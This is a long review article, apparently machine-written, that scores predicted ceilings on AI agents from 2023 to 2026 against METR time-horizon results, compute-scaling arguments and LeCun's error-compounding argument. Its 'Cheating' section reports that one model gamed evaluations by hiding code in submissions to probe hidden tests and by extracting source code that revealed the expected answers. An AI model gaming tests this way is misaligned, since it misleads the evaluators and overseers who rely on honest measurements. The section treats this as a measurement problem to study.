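# Predicted ceilings on trained AI agents and how they fared, 2023–2026

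## What was predicted and how to score a prediction

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, reads the result, and chooses its next action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines agents more loosely, as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies turned agents from experiments into products that write software, search the web and operate computers. Meanwhile, researchers and commentators gave specific reasons why agents would stall on tasks that were long, took many steps or had no fixed answer. Some expected small errors to pile up. Others thought that language models could not plan, or that training would run short of useful feedback. Each of these is a ceiling claim, meaning a statement that trained agents cannot do a kind of task, or will stall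 on it without a new method. By December 2026 there are enough results to check many such claims, but only after settling what they meant.

### How an agent works and how it learns

*Kimi-Researcher* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates the loop with a web-research agent. The model starts with a state containing its instructions, a list of tools and the user's question. At each step, it writes out some reasoning based on the current state and picks an action. If the action is a tool call, software runs the tool and adds the result to the next state. The loop ends when the model picks "finish". Kimi-Researcher averaged 23 reasoning steps per task.

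Developers train the model inside the loop in two ways. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that earned reward. One complete attempt, from first action to reward, is called an episode. Developers also use RL to teach a model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers or acts, and a model trained this way is called a reasoning model.

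*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents are built, explains the use of RL instead of imitation by the cost of good examples. To teach a model to write reports by imitation, someone has to write down every search, reading and decision in a good attempt, and for many tasks this is too expensive. RL needs only a way to judge the outcome. That is easiest for a verifiable task, whose success a program can check, such as code with tests or a formal proof.

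Everything around the model is the scaffold: the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions or helper agents. Sang and colleagues put the contrast in symbols. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model's own rule for choosing actions, where $\theta$ stands for its trained weights. In a pipeline agent, hand-written code $f$ sits on top of that rule and shapes the action $a$:

$$a = f_{\text{pipeline}}(\pi_\theta)$$

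When developers train an agent end to end, the agent's rule for choosing actions is the model's rule, $\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$. The model has practised whole tasks, and the skill is in its weights.

In practice, the effects of training and scaffolding are hard to separate. Moonshot AI trained Kimi-Researcher end to end and credits that training with nearly all of the agent's rise from 8.6% to 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. But the agent also relies on a context manager, which keeps important information and discards documents the model no longer needs. Without one, a naive agent can exceed its text limit within ten rounds of the loop; with it, a single attempt could run for more than fifty. So even a showcase for end-to-end training depends partly on its scaffold, and the scaffold's contribution should be assessed for each result.

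### Long, multi-step and open-ended tasks

A long-horizon task is one that takes a skilled person hours or more and does not split into independent pieces. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives the eight-hour example of making a Python tool that simulates trades on past data thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips, while keeping all of the tool's functions. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among a thousand people.

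In a multi-step task, later actions depend on earlier ones. Such a task can be quite short. For example, Kwa and colleagues include a nine-minute job of finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.

An open-ended task has no fixed answer that a program could check the work against. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an example from November 2026 in which models had to design new tests of AI systems and researchers judged whether the designs were useful.

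The trading tool is a long task with many steps, but it isn't open-ended, because the target is a number. Success there would count against the claim that agents could not work for long stretches, but not against a claim about their judgment.

### The time horizon

Many of the numbers in this debate come from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

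To measure it, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, from one second to 30 hours long. Professionals attempted most of them against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length, $t$. Each agent then tried each task about eight times. Finally the researchers fitted a logistic curve for each agent, with success on one axis and the logarithm of task length on the other:

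$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. Two fitted quantities describe each agent. When $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ fixes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon, in the form that METR (2026) uses in a note on its modelling assumptions:

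$$t_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR first estimated horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. So $h = 137$ minutes, and solving $25 = 137 \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$ gives a slope of about 0.81. The resulting curve predicts a success rate of 89% on a ten-minute task, 36% on a task twice as long as the 50% horizon, and 26% on an eight-hour task. The 99% horizon on the same curve is about half a minute, though METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

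A forecast that agents would manage two-hour software tasks by August 2025 would have been right at a 50% success rate, but too high by a factor of about five at an 80% success rate. This difference between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects common misreadings of the measure. The horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long an agent spends working, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

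The human baseline also comes from skilled contractors who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. A program scores every task in the suite, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noted in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that RL works best on tasks of this kind. A long horizon on these tasks is good evidence about well-specified software work but rather weak evidence about anything open-ended.

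### Three strengths of claim

"Agents can't do that" may mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

A predicted ceiling may mean that a task is impossible in principle. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models, which produce text one word at a time, cannot by themselves plan or verify a plan. One clear counterexample at any date would refute a claim like that, but no number of failures could prove it, since the next model might succeed.

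A predicted ceiling may also mean that agents will stall until somebody finds a new method. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2023 that errors accumulate in any model that writes word by word, and that only a redesign would fix this. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued in 2025 that RL as then practised did not take a model beyond what its base model could already do. It is hard to decide what counts as new. Reasoning models trained with RL reached the public in late 2024, and a critic from 2023 can reply that RL was the missing method. That reply seems fair if the critic had blamed a particular kind of training, such as pretraining on text, but not if the complaint was about language models as such, because a reasoning model is still a language model that writes one word after another.

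The mildest version is that progress will be slow or expensive, which need not mean that anything is impossible. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted in June 2025 that reliable computer-using agents were close, and thought that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back on extended work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained that October that RL learns very little from a long episode. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that limits on the growth of computing power could slow the time-horizon trend, and Sang and colleagues called rewards for open-ended research inherently difficult to define. A claim of this kind can be scored only against the date or price it gives, so without either it is hardly a forecast.

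### The scoring rule

To be scored, a claim needs a task, a threshold, a date (unless it claims outright impossibility) and a mechanism, meaning the reason agents should fail. A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, is a good example of the first three. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, METR had estimated one new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought the forecast was much too low.

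The same case shows why thresholds have to be coarse. The 95% confidence interval around that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains Cotra's whole range. METR says that the choice of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. When METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ. Given these uncertainties, a forecast that was off by less than about a factor of two was not clearly wrong.

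The same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely increases across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

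This report scores a prediction's conclusion and its mechanism separately. Suppose someone said in 2023 that agents would never finish an eight-hour task because every step carries a risk of failure. If an agent then finishes one, the conclusion is wrong, but every step may still carry a risk, only a smaller one than the critic assumed. Agents may also fail as predicted, but for a reason nobody gave.

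Each result is also marked as the work of the model alone or of the model with a scaffold. Since any agent needs tools and a loop, "alone" means with a general-purpose scaffold that contributes no plan or expertise of its own. Changing this kind of software made little difference when METR moved its tests from one system to another. On the new tasks, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 model was 116 minutes under the old system and 119 under the new. It is reasonable to credit a result like that to the model. If the software supplies a plan, an outside checker or a team of helper agents, the credit is shared. For some claims, this distinction determines the score. Kambhampati and colleagues expected language models to plan well when paired with an external verifier, so a success of that sort does not count against their claim.

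There are four verdicts, for conclusions and mechanisms alike:

- Overturned: agents passed the threshold on the task in question. For a mechanism, later results show that the supposed cause is absent or too weak to stop them.
- Overturned in part: agents passed on some of the tasks but not others, or only with help from a scaffold that the claim had not allowed for. For a mechanism, the cause operates in some settings only.
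- Still holds: researchers have run a fair test, and as of December 2026 agents remain below the threshold or the cause still operates. It is no promise about 2027.
- Cannot be scored: the wording leaves the task or the threshold open, or nobody has run a test that would decide it.

### A forecast that cannot be scored

At the start of 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, published a list titled *Review of past predictions*. In it he predicted with "high confidence" that agents would be endlessly hyped that year but "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". A year later he wrote that agents had not been reliable, and counted sixteen of seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct.

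Marcus's forecast has a date and a mechanism, but no specified task or success threshold. For the mechanism, Marcus argued separately that nobody can build reliable agents without first solving hallucination (a model's habit of stating falsehoods as fact), and that agents also need common sense and sound reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's estimates for that model, released in November 2025, as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. By these estimates, Marcus was right if "reliable" means succeeding four times in five on software tasks of several hours, but wrong if it means doing so on twenty-minute tasks.

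The exception for very narrow use cases makes the forecast even harder to score. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, agreed that agents had disappointed, and described one that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. But he made an exception for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which he said had no equivalent in other types of work. Many people earn their living by programming, so it is debatable whether it is a very narrow use case. If it is, the next occupation in which agents do well might be one too. It is then hard to think of a result that would have counted against the forecast, so its conclusion cannot be scored.

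Marcus made a more precise forecast in the same list, that no single system would solve more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks by the end of 2025. Those tasks were the subject of his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. A system that solved five would have proved the forecast wrong. Optimists can make vague forecasts too. The list quotes Elon Musk's guess, from April 2024, that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, but only the date in that guess can be checked.

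### The claims

Marcus's entry is here for its mechanism, which researchers can test even though the forecast itself is too loose.

| Author | Date | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2023 | Every word a model writes carries some chance of error, and the errors accumulate |
| Kambhampati and colleagues | 2024 | Word-by-word generation cannot search for a plan or verify one |
| Marcus | January 2025 | Hallucination, weak common sense and unsound reasoning make agents unreliable |
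| Kwa and colleagues | March 2025 | Limits on computing power slow the growth of time horizons |
| Yue and colleagues | April 2025 | RL makes solutions the base model already had more frequent and adds no new ones |
| Patel | June 2025 | Models do not learn on the job, so they cannot build up knowledge of a long project |
| Patel | June 2025 | Computer use involves long episodes and has little ready-made training data |
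| Karpathy | October 2025 | One reward at the end of a long episode carries little information about which steps helped |
| Sang and colleagues | October 2025 | Open-ended work offers no clear reward to train on |

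## How long a task agents can finish, and forecasts that growth would slow

Kwa and colleagues warned that limits on computing power could slow the growth of time horizons. Within a year, other forecasters gave a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. METR's measurements are the main evidence on whether growth slowed. They cover models from GPT-2, which was released in 2019 and could finish tasks of about two seconds, to models of late 2026, which can finish tasks of about a working week.

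### METR's record

The table gives 50% horizons on METR's first suite of tasks and on the enlarged suite of January 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where METR reports them.

| Model | Released | First suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min (3 to 10 min) | 4 min (2 to 7 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28 min to 1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) |
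| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) |

Between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled almost eleven times in six years, or about once every seven months. Growth was faster among models released since 2023, for which METR found a doubling time of 165 days on the first suite and 131 on the enlarged one. For models released since 2024, the figures were 109 and 89 days. The recent trend is steeper on the enlarged suite because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks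 probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Scaffolds explain little of this growth, most of which comes from the models themselves. METR's change of evaluation system changed the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about a third, which is small compared with the twelvefold rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 in one year. The two effects can't be fully separated, because METR picks a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks.

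In 2026 the newest models began to exceed what the suite could measure. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model was roughly on trend but probably still could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

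*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new set of tasks on 20 November. Some would take people far longer than any task in the old suite, according to Newsroom America, and others, on which models did worse, are more open-ended and require judgment. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, gives the main results: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

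### How far to trust the long end of the scale

Much forecasting relies on this one series. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). But the series is weakest for the longest tasks, where the forecasts disagree most.

The enlarged suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none is longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Cost is the main obstacle to adding more long tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

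The human times are noisy too. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR calculated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR could not rule out that the right correction is zero, or as much as 60%. A cruder check, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowers recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

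A handful of tasks can also change the result substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised them. With the noise correction applied and only the private tasks counted, the horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the bottom of the published interval.

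The shape of the fitted curve can also give an agent a longer 50% horizon when it fails a few very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks of a few seconds, so even rare failures there make the fitted curve flatter. Because the suite has no very long tasks to constrain the other end, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. To test this, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

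These errors matter less for the rate of growth than for any single horizon. Suppose that the horizon $h$ of the best model at date $d$ follows an exponential trend with doubling time $T$:

$$\log_2 h(d) = a + \frac{d}{T}$$

If mistaken human times multiply every horizon by the same factor $k$, the constant $a$ becomes $a + \log_2 k$, and the doubling time $T$ stays the same. When ErnestScribbler counted failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, horizons rose by 28 to 47%, but no variant of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if, for example, METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

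The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may explain part of the speed-up measured from 2024, because models would have crossed that range quickly without improving any faster than before. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the range in February 2025, with a horizon of an hour, and the twelvefold rise over the following year means the horizon doubled every 3.3 months. Even if the harshest correction is right and Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of only 5 hours 20 minutes, the doubling time is about five months, which is still shorter than the earlier seven.

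### Cheating

A model can sometimes pass a task's automated scoring without doing the work. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Its staff look for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before anyone changes a score.

Cheating became a serious problem for the measurements in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run on the same simple scaffold. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR said the resulting time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

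Suppose, for example, that an agent passes 60% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks, and that a quarter of those passes involved cheating. If the cheating counts as success, the rate is 60%. If it counts as failure, the rate is 45%, which moves the 50% horizon from above eight hours to below it. Dropping the suspect attempts gives 53%. None of these is obviously the right choice. An agent that cheated hasn't shown that it could do the task, but it may well have been able to, in which case counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability.

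Cheating is also one of the few errors that could distort the trend in horizons as well as their level. If newer models cheat more, in ways that reviewers miss, horizons will seem to grow faster than they do. METR adds that the prompts in its own scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so the rates depend partly on the test. The doubling time of 3.6 months therefore deserves some caution. Kinniment and colleagues say in their full title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

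### The argument from computing power

The most detailed case for a slowdown is about the share of computing power that goes to RL. When the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, companies were spending far more on pretraining than on RL, so they could increase RL spending many times over without a much larger total budget. Once RL took up a large part of the budget, RL spending could grow only as fast as the budget did.

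In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, argued that the rapid gains of reasoning models might slow. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as its predecessor, o1. He estimated that the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while the total compute behind the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. At those rates, RL compute would catch up with the total by around 2026, and its growth would then slow.

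The arithmetic is simple. Let $s_0$ be RL's starting share of training compute, $g$ the factor by which RL grows each year and $c$ the factor by which the total grows. RL would take up the whole budget after

$$t^{*} = \frac{\ln(1/s_0)}{\ln(g/c)}$$

years. A tenfold rise every four months makes $g = 1000$, and $c = 4$. If RL began at 1% of the budget (a figure chosen only for illustration), $t^{*}$ is about ten months. The starting share hardly matters: at 0.1% the answer is only fifteen months. The change afterwards would be abrupt. If every tenfold increase in RL buys roughly the same improvement, RL would go from three such increases a year to 0.6, and its contribution to progress would shrink by a factor of five.

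In October 2025 Toby Ord reached the gloomier conclusion that the gains to be had from small amounts of RL compute were nearly exhausted. He drew on OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on a mathematics competition. As he read them, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, whereas letting the model think for a hundred times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. On that reading, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as longer thinking does for the same gain. Ord estimated that matching the step from one GPT generation to the next would take something like a millionfold increase in RL compute. An increase that large was feasible while RL was a tiny part of training, but xAI had reported using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining in its Grok 4 model.

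In February 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the argument to time horizons. According to the post, before 2024 horizons had grown about threefold a year, doubling roughly every seven months, and they were now growing about tenfold a year. The post forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable fraction of spending on compute.

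Decent evidence supports the argument's premise that RL drove the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where many tasks are verifiable. It found no speed-up on a further test in which models had no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL had not focused on such setups, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with confidence.

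The weaker premise is that nothing else would speed up when RL slowed down, but pretraining sped up in 2026. METR calculated from figures OpenAI published in November that the text-prediction error of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the fairly mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once in a model from around March 2026 and soon followed it with several larger training runs. gw does not insist that this is true, only that other explanations should have to beat it. If it is true, the speedup is a one-off and may have delayed the slowdown without removing its cause.

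AI itself may be a more lasting source of faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The argument from computing power is that limited compute will slow growth, but researchers who work faster can also get more out of the same amount of compute.

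### Did growth slow?

You's argument included an approximate date, 2026, but no figure for capabilities. A return to seven-month doublings is a fair threshold, since that was the pace before RL took off. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. A year of growth at the old pace would have taken the best models to about 17 or 18 hours. The reported result was a working week, which is 2.3 times as long if it means 40 hours. This overturns the prediction of a slowdown by 2026, but only narrowly, because a factor of two is within the ordinary uncertainty of these measurements and the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

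The mechanism behind You's forecast can't be scored, because companies rarely say how they divide compute between pretraining and RL, so outsiders don't know whether RL's share has stopped growing. RL may have slowed down exactly as forecast while pretraining and AI-assisted research made up the difference.

It is too early to judge the February 2026 forecast, because its window runs until the end of 2027. Doubling every seven months from 12 hours in February would have given about 29 hours by November, which nobody could reliably distinguish from 40. A slowdown that began last summer would also barely change a doubling time fitted to several years of models. Ord's argument and the warning from Kwa and colleagues cannot be scored either, because they included neither a date nor a threshold.

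The smoothness of the curve so far is weak evidence of what comes next. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing, but it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. Small changes in the data would greatly shift the estimated plateau of such a curve.

### Forecasts with dates

Some forecasters expected faster growth than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding reasonably compelling arguments that a great expansion of RL and larger training runs would drive very fast progress in 2025, possibly to a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. Eight hours was 3.5 times GPT-5's estimated horizon on the first suite and 2.2 times its estimate on the enlarged one, where the upper end of the model's interval is exactly eight hours. The forecast was still a miss, but a smaller one than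 it seemed at the time. The first model in METR's record with an estimate above eight hours was Claude Opus 4.6, six months later.

Greenblatt also wrote that companies had greatly expanded RL by August 2025, and that this had produced steady growth in task length without any very large jump. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run.

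*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, missed its early benchmark dates by more. Commenters on the forum post by tdo checked two of them when GPT-5 came out. The scenario required a score of 85% by the end of August 2025 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, and the best score was about 75%. Its graph of 80% horizons reached about four hours at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, which then had the longest measured 50% horizon, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of the scenario's figure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds a far larger gap on work inside AI companies.

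The same scenario now looks too slow on another measure. Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote *AI 2027*, calculated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. This measurement is much less direct than a benchmark score because it depends on METR's estimate for a single company, and a speed-up near the bottom of METR's range would not support the conclusion that reality is ahead. Still, it means the missed benchmark dates of 2025 are poor evidence that everything else in the scenario would come late.

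Cotra's January 2026 median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was too low. Cotra had started from the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case growth had sped up. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

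A horizon of 40 hours in November suggests that Cotra judged the original forecast too harshly. It is 1.7 times the January median and at the 80th percentile, so by the factor-of-two rule the forecast was low but not clearly wrong. The revised guess looks too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The comparison is rough, because METR's new tasks include more open-ended work than the suite Cotra had in mind, and agents might do better on ordinary software tasks alone.

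Cotra also doubted that the measure would keep its meaning much beyond this point. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project is easier to split, and a project that takes years of work nearly always should be split. Perhaps very few year-long tasks are as hard to divide as debugging. If so, agents that could reliably handle 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some of them managing the others and keeping careful records. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

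## The prediction that small errors would compound

A task that takes a person a week of work has many steps, and an agent can go wrong at any of them. Yann LeCun's claim, the earliest in the table, implies that such errors should have stopped language models long before they reached tasks of that length.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun made the argument in March 2023, in a position statement for a debate at New York University on whether language models need sensory grounding. It fits on one slide, which includes the line "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and which LeCun (2024) used again in a lecture the following January. An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each in the light of those before it. Suppose that every new token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, an answer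 of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.1\%$, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about 0.005% of the time, or once in 22,000 attempts. Training that halves $e$ only doubles the length of answer a model can produce at a given success rate. LeCun granted that training could make $e$ smaller, but in posts reproduced on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he insisted that it could not remove the problem. He said a solution would have to make language models non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency.

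The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake now does not change the chance of a mistake later, and that the model never recovers once its text has left the set of correct answers. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether these assumptions describe the systems that people run.

Whether a model can recover from an error depends partly on what counts as a correct answer. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, gave a small Llama 3 model the false opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook instead, though in other attempts it carried on with the wrong company. If a correct answer can't contain any false statements, the corrected text is still wrong, and errors are permanent by definition.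 But people who give an agent a task mostly care about the result. If an answer only has to end up right, then $e$ should count only the errors that the model never corrects, which may be much rarer than errors overall.

### What recovery changes

A model with two states makes the difference clear. At each step, an agent that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$, and an agent that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$. If $x_n$ is the chance of being on track after $n$ steps, then

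$$x_{n+1} = (1-e)\,x_n + r\,(1-x_n)$$

For an agent that starts on track, the solution is

$$x_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

The second term shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the agent is on track a fraction $r/(e+r)$ of the time. When $r = 0$, the expression reduces to LeCun's formula.

With $e = 0.1\%$ again and $r = 1\%$, the agent needs 100 steps on average to notice and repair a mistake. Its long-run share of time on track is $0.01/0.011$, or 91%. Even if it recovers as rarely as it goes wrong, the share is 50%, however long the task.

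Some errors are permanent. An agent may delete data that it cannot restore, or misread its instructions at the start and never find out. If every step also has a probability $u$ of a permanent error, the chance of being on track after $n$ steps is $x_n(1-u)^n$. The decline is then exponential again, but at a rate set by $u$ instead of $e$. The last column of the table uses $u = 0.001\%$, or one permanent error in 100,000 steps.

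| Steps | No recovery | Recovery | Recovery, with rare permanent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 91% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 91% | 82% |
| 100,000 | effectively 0 | 91% | 33% |

LeCun's argument therefore holds for errors that are never corrected, and its practical importance depends on how common those are. Agents are better placed to notice their mistakes than a model that writes an essay in one go, because a failed test or an error message can reveal them. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by a later model. They found that the earlier model tended to repeat actions that had not worked, while the later one was much better at adapting to its mistakes. Agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback.

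### Long tasks with the planning removed

The two-state model keeps $e$ fixed throughout the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests whether that is realistic with a simple task. A language model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Because the model is given both the plan, in the form of the words, and the knowledge it needs, in the dictionary, a wrong total can only come from faulty execution.

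Before running the experiment, they turned LeCun's formula round. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects itself, it can complete a task with success rate $s$ up to a length of

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

When $p$ rises from 99% to 99.9%, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. This tenfold increase comes from a gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single questions. The mathematics behind LeCun's pessimism is therefore also a reason to expect rapid growth in task length once single steps are nearly perfect.

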